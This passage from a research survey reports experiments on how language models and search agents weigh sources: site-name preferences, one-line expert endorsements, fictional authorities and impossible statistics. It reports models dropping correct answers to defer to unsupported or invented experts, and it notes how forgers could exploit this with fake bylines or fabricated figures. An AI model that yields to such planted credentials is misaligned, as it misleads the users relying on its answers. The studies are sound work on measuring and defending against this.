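Models were inconsistent about credentials too. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with their follower counts on X, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour smaller accounts when asked directly, but gave more weight to larger ones when choosing articles. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently when it was written as "50 years old" rather than "established in 1976", which mean the same thing in 2026. The only credential that models treated consistently was a scientific publication's h5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite its recent papers. Every model valued a higher index, both when asked directly and when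 choosing articles.

Because of these reversals, a model's description of its own standards is weak evidence of what it will do. If a user asks an assistant whether it trusts content farms, the answer will probably be no, but that answer can't replace a test in which a content farm and a better source disagree.

### Twelve agents on the live web

In an ordinary search, the items differ in quality as well as in name. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) matched the items statistically to account for this. The study gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scientific papers to 12 agents, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Llama-4-Maverick. Each agent wrote its own query, received up to ten live results and selected those it judged worth showing to the user. The agents saw each result's title, snippet and web address but couldn't open the page.

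A request might be for a machine-washable shirt under $50. A separate model, which couldn't see the sites' names or addresses, checked which of the request's requirements each result met. Human annotators agreed with its judgments about as often as they agreed with each other. Two results from different sites formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements.

An agent may still favour whatever comes first, so the researchers showed it the same ten results ten times, moving every item along one place each time, until each had appeared once in every position. They could then compare the agent's choices when the Walmart shirt was in third place with its choices when the eBay shirt was in third place. If the agent selected only the Walmart shirt, Walmart won. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

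Raw winning percentages would mislead, because one site might happen to face weak opponents. Song and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from the results of their matches, in a version that allows for ties. Each site gets a rating β, with the average site at 0, and a tie parameter ν controls how common ties are. When a site meets an average one, its chances of winning, losing and tying are in the proportions e^β, 1 and ν × e^(β/2). The site's preference score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing:

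score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

If a site has a rating of 0.4 and the tie parameter is 1, its wins, losses and ties are in the proportions 1.49, 1 and 1.22, approximately, which add up to 3.71. The site therefore wins about 40% of the time, loses 27% and ties 33%. Its score is wins minus losses, or about 13 percentage points, so the agent should select its items that much more often than equally suitable items from an average site.

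All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others in every domain. The table gives the range of scores for some of the most frequent sites.

| Site | Request | Lowest score among the 12 agents | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 | +25 |
| Target | Shopping | 0 | +12 |
| eBay | Shopping | −18 | +23 |
| YouTube | Shopping | −35 | −12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
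| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology (language technology papers) | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv (a server for preprints) | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium (a blogging platform) | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The agents agreed on most of these sites but not on eBay. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern for larger models. Neither study tested the leading models of December 2026, but given these trends, it would be unwise to assume that those models no longer have such preferences.

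Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time across models and domains. It did so only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when neither site was clearly preferred or avoided.

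The 68% doesn't mean that agents usually chose badly. For GPT-5.6-Luna in shopping, the avoided site had the better item in 644 of these comparisons and the preferred site had it in 7,313. The agent chose wrongly in about 92% of the first group and almost none of the second, for an overall error rate of 7% or 8%. But always choosing the preferred site would have been wrong 644 times, which is also 8%. In these comparisons, then, the agent did hardly better than if it had looked only at the sites' names.

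Some of this avoidance looks justified. Among the sites that appeared often in shopping results, most agents avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, and a video about a shirt is of little use to someone who wants to buy one. The matching couldn't fully account for this. For the scholarly requests, the researchers left out the requirement that a result be a paper because they assumed every result would be one. The search still returned plenty of Medium posts and Reddit threads, and a post describing the right method could count as equal to the paper. The contrast between Booking.com and Expedia is better evidence of a preference for the name, since both sites offer the same service.

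### Hiding and swapping the names

Even Booking.com and Expedia write their listings differently, so two more experiments tested the names directly. In the first, Song and colleagues removed the web addresses from the saved results and replaced site names in the text with "the website", then compared the agents' choices with and without this information. Restoring it raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models tested, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

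These changes are smaller than the typical scores. Among the most frequent sites, the median score was +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Much of the original preference therefore probably came from the items or the style of their text, but the address also had a clear effect. An operator who buys a domain that agents prefer can expect to gain some of that advantage.

In the second experiment, the agent had to choose between two matched items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers kept the text fixed and swapped the addresses. In shopping, agents were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose an item when it had the preferred address, depending on the model. The effect was largest in Llama-4-Maverick, which chose the item with the preferred address 82% of the time. The effects were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to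 24 points), and a few of the hotel results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The agent can also infer the type of page from its address. If a product listing appears under a YouTube address, the agent may reasonably conclude that the link leads to a video. This inference could explain part of the swap effect, but not a preference between two ordinary shops.

### When reputation is evidence and when it is a shortcut

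A site's name is useful evidence when it provides information that the text doesn't. Suppose 80% of shirts of a certain kind at Walmart cost less than $50, compared with 60% at eBay. If neither site's snippet includes a price, a buyer with a $50 limit should choose Walmart. If both snippets list a price of $45, the site's name provides no further information about the price, and a buyer who cares only about price should have no preference.

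Song and colleagues' agents often reasoned in the first way. One agent, offered two sets of *Star Wars* clothing without prices, chose Walmart's over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing". Another chose a rug at Home Depot partly because it expected that site to show a clear price. Both arguments have the right form, but the agents had no figures to support them. The agents couldn't click on the links, as a person would have, so the experiment probably made them rely on reputation more than an agent that can open pages would.

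The sites the agents preferred tended to have better items. Among the 20 most frequent sites, the correlation between a site's preference score and the average share of requirements its items met was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. It was positive for every model in every domain. So an agent that knows nothing else about two items has some reason to follow these preferences. But the preference scores come from pairs of items that already met the same requirements, so a site's average quality should matter only for things the requirements didn't cover, such as delivery, returns or the risk of a counterfeit.

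A preference becomes a shortcut when the model uses a name instead of evidence it already has. Song and colleagues showed how training can produce such a shortcut. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, that no model had an opinion about, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between two products. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model two answers and makes the better one more likely. The better product always met exactly one more requirement than the other. Kelto's name was on the better product 80% of the time in one version of the training data, 50% in another, and 20% in a third.

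The test then used pairs of products that met the same requirements. The models chose each shop about half the time both before training and after training on the 50% version. After the 80% version they chose the favoured shop in 70% to 75% of cases, and after the 20% version in 25% to 29%. The models had learned to use the shop's name, which predicted the right answer four times out of five. Training had not rewarded the name itself, and a model could always have found the better product by reading both listings.

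The same ability to learn from patterns can be useful. In an experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), models learned about fictional chatbots from conflicting descriptions in two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other training examples matched one publication more often than the other, and the models came to give the more reliable publication's answers. They had no other way to decide which description was right, so relying on the publications' track records was reasonable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) likewise suggest in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models may learn such trust without explicit teaching.

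Nobody has shown where commercial models' preferences come from. Khan and colleagues tested whether the preferences match how often outlets' names appear in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public collections of training text. They didn't match. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. Later training does make a difference, because two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences.

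Even a well-founded reputation can mislead a model that applies it to the wrong claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark called Learn2Discern, which distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment. According to the paper, a central weakness of any single rating for a source is that credibility depends on the particular claim. For example, a high rating for *Space Daily* on rocket launches would be little evidence that its medical advice is reliable.

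### What small and new sites lose

A model can reason soundly and still pass over an honest small site, because if it can't tell unfamiliar honest sites from content farms, it has to discount them all. Song and colleagues' shopping results give some idea of the size of this effect. They classed most sites as neutral, meaning the data showed no clear preference for or against them. When a neutral site had the better item and a preferred site had the worse one, the median agent chose the worse item about 35% of the time. When the preferred site had the better item, the agent chose the neutral site's worse one only about 11% of the time.

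These figures don't rate the smallest sites individually. A site needed at least 15 matched pairs to get its own rating, and the researchers pooled the rest into a single opponent. Sites that the search engine never returned aren't in the data at all. For shopping and hotels, preferences also seem to track quality less well further down the list. When Song and colleagues widened their comparison from the ten most frequent sites to the top 30, the correlation between preference and average quality fell from 0.82 to 0.58 for shopping and from 0.71 to 0.47 for hotels, but rose from 0.49 to 0.71 for papers.

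The disadvantage could also grow. Song and colleagues warn that if developers train new models on the choices of old ones, the favoured sites will appear as the right answer even more often. Their experiment with Kelto and Varnis suggests that the next model would then favour those sites even when a competitor's item was just as good. A new site would have few chances to supply examples that might correct this preference.

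A famous name can matter less when models have better information about each seller. In another test, Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon, most of them little known, using data on prices, delivery times and customer ratings. The models gave most weight to ratings and price. Whether Amazon itself sold or shipped the product had much less effect on their choices than on those of Amazon's algorithm for picking a default seller. This helps small sellers with satisfied customers, but new sellers have no ratings yet.

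## How models respond to named people and their credentials

Readers often know nothing about an author except a name and a title, whereas a shop has customer ratings and a newspaper has a history. The byline "Dr. Helen Marwick, endocrinologist" implies that this person exists, that she has a medical qualification, that the qualification covers the question, and that she holds the view in the article. An endorsement is a report that a named person or institution supports a claim, with or without reasons.

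In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, most models trusted private individuals less than institutions, but those individuals had no stated qualifications. Adding one can make a large difference. In several experiments, one line about an expert's opinion was enough to make a model give up a correct answer.

### One line from a doctor

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four exam datasets, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each question came in nine versions. One had no endorsement, and the other eight ended with a line attributing an answer to a person of one of four ranks. In medicine, these were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. Each endorser backed the right answer in one version and a wrong one in another. The endorsers gave no arguments, so only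 their rank could make one endorsement more persuasive than another.

The clearest results came from a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without an endorsement, its accuracy on the medical dataset MedQA was 54.3%. The table shows how each endorser changed that figure.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed | Change in entropy, wrong answer endorsed |
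|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −0.127 | −0.019 | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −0.049 | −0.033 | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | +0.116 | −0.093 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 | −0.261 |

The model's accuracy rose to 92.4% when the physician was right and fell to 18.7% when the physician was wrong, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so lower entropy means more confidence. The model became less confident when a student or resident backed a wrong answer, and more confident when the physician did. If the figures use natural logarithms, the fall of 0.261 with the physician is roughly the difference between giving four answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and giving them 65%, 15%, 10% and 10%. This is an average over all the questions, but the model got more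 than four-fifths of them wrong in the physician condition, so most of the extra confidence was probably in wrong answers. If so, a program that asks for human review only when the model's confidence is low would miss many of these errors.

The model was less accurate when the first-year student was right (41.6%) than when the student was wrong (52.4%), as if the student's support were evidence against an answer. Two of Google's Gemma models showed the same pattern. Treating support this way makes sense only if the person does worse than guessing, and a medical student presumably does a little better, so this is the incredulity error applied to a person of low rank.

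In all four datasets, higher-ranking endorsers generally moved the models further in both directions. Some of the details are less reliable. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D, so the four "reasoning" models wrote out no reasoning before they answered. The results don't show how those models would have behaved if they had. Several models also scored close to chance on MedQA without an endorsement (Phi-4, for example, scored 27.2%), which suggests that the method failed to draw out much of their knowledge. The models changed their answers most often in algebra, where none scored above 36.2% without an endorsement, so they had little knowledge to counter the endorsement. The study tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

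### Experts, friends and other models

A model can defer to experts even when the prompt doesn't rank their expertise. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) simply called some sources "experts". They gave 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt reported that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time, whoever gave it.

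On the reading questions, the models answered wrongly 10% to 12% of the time on their own. The rate was 16.0% when nine other models backed the wrong answer and 36.5% when nine experts did. The gap was similar for multi-step reasoning (15.5% and 39.0%) and moral judgment (38.7% and 63.9%), though the models made many more errors on the moral questions to begin with. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine other models.

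Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much the odds changed for Llama. On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900 on average, compared with about 40 for nine models and 10 for nine friends. If the members of each group had judged independently, this would equal a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for each expert and 1.3 for each friend. A ratio of 2.4 isn't high for a real expert, but it is harder to justify on these questions, because the model had been given the relevant passage and had no information about whether the experts had judged independently.

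In a further test, the models saw conflicting answers from one human and one other language model. They changed their original answers on only 7.1% of the reading questions when the human was an expert and 4.1% when the human was a friend. When they did change, they adopted the expert's answer 91% of the time but the friend's only 40%. Another model's opinion therefore influenced them less than an expert's and apparently somewhat more than a friend's. If the same holds on the web, a forum user with first-hand experience may have less influence than an AI-written page.

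### Does changing the answer help?

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested whether models correct their wrong answers and keep their right ones when asked to reconsider. The researchers used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the question. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider under one of three conditions: with no other opinion, after an anonymous assistant disagreed, or after an assistant "specialized in" the field disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave the opposite answer without any reasons. The "expert" was another AI system, so the experiment tested the effect of a label of expertise, not a human credential.

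With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always corrects it and changing a right one always spoils it. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the rate at which the model changes wrong answers, and h the rate at which it changes right ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Revision helps only if b ÷ h is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

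GPT-4o-mini's initial answers were right 87.0% of the time, so to become more accurate it had to change its wrong answers at more than 6.7 times the rate of its right ones. When the expert disagreed, it changed 28.2% of its wrong answers and 16.9% of its right ones, a ratio of only 1.7. It corrected 3.7% of all answers but made 14.7% wrong, so its accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

The table separates the total effect of expert disagreement from the part due to the word "specialized". All figures are in percentage points. The last four models answered at most 250 questions each, with different prompts, so their figures are less certain and not directly comparable with the others.

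| Model | Accuracy after expert disagreement, compared with first answer | Extra changes of answer, expert compared with anonymous | Accuracy, expert compared with anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −11.0 | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | −16.1 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −6.8 | −1.9 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.3 | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.9 | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −8.8 | +6.8 | −5.2 |
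| Grok-4.5 | −4.8 | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | −2.7 | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Claude-Sonnet-4 lost the most accuracy, but the expert label explains little of the loss, since the model lost about as much when the dissent was anonymous. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 1.4 points from anonymous disagreement but lost accuracy when the disagreement carried the expert label. Claude-Opus-4.8 was the only model that changed its answers selectively enough to benefit, but it changed only seven of 249, so this result could easily be luck.

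The prompts in the main experiment also differed slightly in their filler text. A cleaner test gave the anonymous assistant and the expert the same two-sentence argument and varied only the sentence about expertise. That sentence increased the share of answers that models changed. The increase was 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3) for the four newer models combined.

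So newer models may be less sensitive to the label, although GPT-5.6-terra was about as sensitive as GPT-4o-mini when the assistant gave no argument. But *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that newer and larger models were no better than others at giving reliable news sources more weight than unreliable ones.

Models also responded to unsupported statements in the prompt about the expert's reliability. When the prompt added "but they may be wrong", Claude-Sonnet-4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. It changed 7.4% for an anonymous assistant. When the prompt added that the expert had answered similar questions correctly before, Gemini-2.5-Flash changed 9.0% of its answers instead of 4.6%. If models treat authors on the web the same way, an honest doctor who admits uncertainty will lose influence, and someone who invents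 a doctor can make that doctor more influential by writing a better biography.

### When deference is reasonable

These experiments make deference look worse than it would be with real experts. Tang and Lin's expert always contradicted the model's first answer, so the expert was wrong whenever the model had been right, which was 87% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. A real specialist who had read the excerpt would disagree mainly when the model had made a mistake, so the disagreement would be useful evidence.

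The physicians in Mammen and colleagues' experiment were wrong half the time, a higher error rate than most patients would accept. We can estimate how the DeepSeek model would do with more accurate physicians if it responded to right and wrong endorsements as it did in the experiment. With a physician who was right 90% of the time, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 92.4% + 0.1 × 18.7%, or about 85%, compared with 54.3% on its own. The endorsement would lower the model's accuracy only if the physician were right less than about 48% of the time. These estimates assume that physicians make no more of their mistakes on questions the model would have answered correctly. Even if they do, their endorsements would still help unless the physicians were very inaccurate.

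The model also had no way to verify the endorsement, since it couldn't ask the physician for reasons or look up a licence. One of the published sample prompts labels the endorsement a "Hint", which a model could fairly take as a sign that the endorsement was meant to help. Resisting the expert is easier to defend in Tang and Lin's experiment, where the excerpt usually settled the question and the expert added nothing.

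Models don't defer on everything. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a counterclaim to its own position. The researchers attributed the counterclaim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and backed it with one of four kinds of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They calculated how readily each model moved:

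trust elasticity = points moved toward the counterclaim ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

Source authority and evidence strength each range from 1 to 4. A one-point shift scores 1 when the source and evidence are both at level 1, and 1/16 when both are at level 4. On clearly false claims, average scores were low, ranging from 0.024 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.264 for Llama-3.3-70B. All four models shifted more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone produced a larger shift.

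A credential may therefore help a forger more when the claim is exaggerated than when it is absurd. A model that would reject "cinnamon cures diabetes" from any doctor might accept Dr. Marwick's claim that cinnamon lowers blood sugar by 27%.

### Expertise in the wrong field

An expertise mismatch occurs when someone with real or stated expertise in one field backs a claim in another. For example, "Dr. Eleni Nicolaou", a supposed art therapist, commented on morning sunlight.

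Models can match a publication to a topic. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for health and medical papers, but only 19% for computer vision papers. General prestige still mattered, and *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked highly in every field. For computational linguistics papers, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* beat a specialist conference on machine translation.

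A model needs to know only what a journal publishes to match it to a topic, but to check an author's expertise it must test each claim in the byline. Checking only whether the author's field fits the topic would catch Nicolaou writing about sunlight. Dr. Marwick would pass that check, since endocrinologists do treat diabetes and whoever invented her chose the title for that reason.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* suggests that language models can match people to topics in a shallow way. One experiment attributed impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In earlier research with about 10,000 people in 24 countries, readers had found such statements more credible from the scientist. The paper's six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either rated the two speakers about equally or rated the spiritual leader higher.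 When the researcher replaced the New-Age vocabulary with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", most of the models rated the physicist higher. The new statements were also meaningless, so the models seem to have matched the speaker's profession to the vocabulary, whether or not the statement made sense. The experiment used only two statements of each kind.

Another experiment in the paper replaced titles with a track record. In an invented village, two people predict each week whether the river will rise or fall. In the log of their predictions, one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Both then explain other local events, such as a fever that returns every summer. The proposed causes include goat pens and spirits from the burial ground. The model rates how likely an explanation is, from 0 to 100, and the researcher compares its ratings when the better forecaster endorses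 the explanation with its ratings when the worse one does.

For new river forecasts, the better forecaster's endorsement added 15.5 to 41.1 points more than the other's. For natural explanations of other events, it added 18.2 to 30.3 points more in five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, the better forecaster had almost no advantage outside river forecasts. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, forecasting skill counted as much for explaining fevers as for predicting the river. Some credit is reasonable, since a careful observer of rivers may be careful about other things, but skill at predicting water levels does little to prepare someone to trace a disease. For explanations involving spirits, the advantage was at most 5.8 points.

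These models treated expertise in one practical subject as extending to others, but not to spiritual claims. Their view of the forecaster also depended on an unchecked account of where the predictions came from. When the better forecaster attributed the predictions to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave less extra weight to that person's natural explanations, although the log was the same.

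Models may detect that a person's profession doesn't fit the topic without acting on it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small models as users asked work-related questions. They averaged a model's internal activity for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences from beginners, and took the difference as a direction that represents expertise. The activity generally pointed further in this direction when users gave a profession relevant to the question than when they gave an unrelated one. But the study looked at the user's competence, not an outside author's, and didn't test whether the models believed the experts more.

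*BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can find passages likely to bias a reader. Its definition of authority bias includes citing an impressive authority from an irrelevant field. In its example of a biased passage, "Dr Helena Marsh, a leading nutrition expert", warns about a product without citing evidence. In the unbiased version, she reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes from a study she led in *The Lancet*. The two versions argue differently, but a fabricator could write either, and a model could label both correctly without knowing whether Marsh or her study existed.

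### People who don't exist

Most working doctors' names probably don't appear in a model's training data, so the model can infer little from an unfamiliar name. A model responding sensibly would discuss the person's argument on its merits and add that it can't confirm who they are.

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, had GPT-5.1 interview nine models about eight well-known concepts, such as natural selection and Newton's second law. GPT-5.1 asked for the main idea, an example and a verifiable detail, and then introduced something false. This was often an invented authority, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", whose thesis the model had to evaluate. Nothing in the question indicated that she was fictional. A final question gave the model a chance to retract or elaborate. Baxi had searched Google Scholar to check that the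 fabrications didn't exist.

A panel of three language models graded each reply for accuracy from 0 to 1. In 18% of the conversations, the reply to the fabrication scored below 0.5, meaning it contained more errors than correct information. This figure doesn't measure how often models accepted invented experts, because Baxi also used false historical claims and invented technical terms and didn't report results for each type separately. A reply could also contain errors unrelated to the professor. No humans checked the grades. A model that discusses Vance's thesis may also be going along with the interviewer's premise without believing that she exists.

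Models that replied more accurately to the fabrication had lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.817), which seems to contradict Baxi's conclusion that rejecting fabrications is the best predictor of a model's overall robustness. The scoring formula may explain this, since it divides by a measure of accuracy and so lowers the scores of models that stay accurate when their replies are otherwise poor. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on that measure but fell into the lowest category, "brittle". The test is a useful way to introduce fictional experts, but its ranking is not a good guide to which models resist them.

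In a case from *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark of logical fallacies, GPT-4 stated a historical fact correctly and held to it when first challenged. It backed down when the challenger cited the nonexistent "National Transportation Heritage Foundation" and an endorsement from Harvard. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a single case can't show how often this happens.

### Looking an author up

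Outside a controlled test, a search agent can look up an unfamiliar name such as Professor Vance, find no staff page or publications, and give her less weight. But the experiments by Mammen and colleagues, Bajaj and Tiganj, Tang and Lin and Baxi gave their models only brief descriptions of the sources and did not test searches for them. They therefore don't show whether an agent would look up an author, or whether changing the biography on a web page would change the agent's answer.

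Access to search tools doesn't guarantee that an agent will use them this way. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that investigate a question over many steps. On average across six setups, they adopted misleading claims from high-authority sources 61.0% of the time and from low-authority sources 46.2% of the time. The authority was institutional, though, so named authors might have a different effect.

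A direct test would give an agent the same article with a biography of a real endocrinologist, an invented one or a real art therapist, or with no author. It would record the agent's searches as well as its answer, since an agent could look the author up and then ignore what it found. Researchers already use part of this design with human readers. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), participants in 27 countries rated posts on X whose authors had no title, "Dr." or "MD", and a relevant or irrelevant background.

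The DeepSeek model's results suggest how much such a check could help. Suppose half the physicians who endorse answers are real and right 90% of the time, and the other half are invented and always endorse a wrong answer. The endorsements would then be right 45% of the time, and the model would score about 52%, slightly below the 54.3% it scored alone. If an agent checked every name in a medical register and ignored the invented doctors, its score would rise to about 70%. But a forger could defeat the check by using a real endocrinologist's name, just as content farms already use the names of real journalists.

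## How citations, statistics and scientific style affect belief

Anyone can make a text look reliable by adding references, exact figures and technical vocabulary. An early test suggested that such features did little to sway language models. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage from each side and recorded which one its answer matched. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made a passage no more convincing, and sometimes less. Relevance had a much larger effect. The model's answer matched a passage substantially more often when the passage began with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations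 old. According to *MillStone* (2025), a study of models' open-mindedness, other early work by Aggarwal and colleagues found, however, that adding statistics and quotations to a text was highly effective at raising its rank in AI search. Experiments in 2026 compared valid statistics with impossible ones and real citations with fabricated ones, distinctions the earlier experiments had not made.

Suppose the cinnamon article had no byline but said that a trial of 240 adults found a 27% reduction, with a margin of error of three points. A content farm could have invented these figures, but a careful reader can sometimes test them by checking whether they are consistent with one another.

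### One analyst against three colleagues

Pradhan and Goley tested whether models make this kind of check. The model plays an assistant in a workplace messaging channel, where four sources disagree about a number. It has to give a single estimate and explain how it weighted the sources. In the venture capital version, the number is the share of customers that a fictional company retains. It is about 85% according to a partner in the firm, 82% according to a bank's research, 80% according to a business that works with the company, and 49% according to an analyst. The other two versions concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of an infection.

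The analyst's message comes in six forms. These examples are from trials in which the analyst's estimate was 75%.

| Form of the message | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | A "churn model" gives about 75% |
| Plausible method | The same, plus 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts and a standard statistical correction |
| Plausible method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
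| Plausible method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
| Unsuitable method | "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, with a measure of fit (R² = 0.89) |

Anyone who knows the standard formula for a percentage can see that the narrow interval is impossible:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

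With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400 accounts, the margin is about ±1.7 percentage points. The analyst reports a margin of 0.03 points, which would require about eight million accounts.

The other two flaws are harder to spot. The advertising analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003, meaning that a result this extreme would occur by chance three times in 100,000 if the campaign had no effect. But there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The infection analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley argue that measurement noise limits this correlation to about 0.75, but they also mention published values of up to about 0.87, so 0.97 is better described as implausible than impossible.

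To measure how far the analyst moved a model, they used the Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other three sources, or about 82% in the example. If the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, the index is (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = 0.82, so the model has moved 82% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure. An index of 0 means the model stayed with the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

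When the analyst was the only dissenter, describing a plausible method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. Impossible statistics raised it nearly as much. Disclosing the sources' conflicts of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average, and presenting the partner as senior had almost no effect.

| Model | Index with valid statistics | Index with impossible statistics |
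|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Part of each index reflects the description of the method, which was the same in both columns, so Pradhan and Goley looked only at what the statistics added. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. A reader who had checked the interval would have given it no credit, and might have trusted the analyst less for reporting it.

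Models might also move their estimates toward a precise number without finding its source more credible. To test this, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, and the analyst who made a bare claim 7% to 36% of the time. The models therefore found the analyst more credible because of the statistics and the method.

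Jargon from the wrong field had little effect on the estimates, so the models weren't responding to technical vocabulary alone. They may have been judging the methods sensibly. In the advertising version, the plausible analyst describes an experiment that withheld the ads from some regions, while the other analyst fits a complicated statistical model to advertising data. Most statisticians would prefer the experiment. The plausible messages were also longer and gave more detail about where the data came from. OLMo was less discerning when asked which source it would rely on, choosing the analyst with the unsuitable method and statistics 78% of the time.

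### Noticing a flaw and using the number anyway

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by showing them only the analyst's claim and asking them to review its statistics. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw.

The table compares these results with the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 in the four-source thread. Influence is how much the model's estimate changed when the analyst switched between a high and a low figure, as a share of the total for all four sources. Equal weighting would give each source 25%.

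| Version | Reviews that found the flaw, range across six models | Influence on Opus 4.5, method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 95–100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 0–23% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Infection | 20–97% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the venture capital version, where almost every review found the flaw, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about as much influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics. The 74% figure averages this version with two others in which impossible statistics were at least as influential as valid ones.

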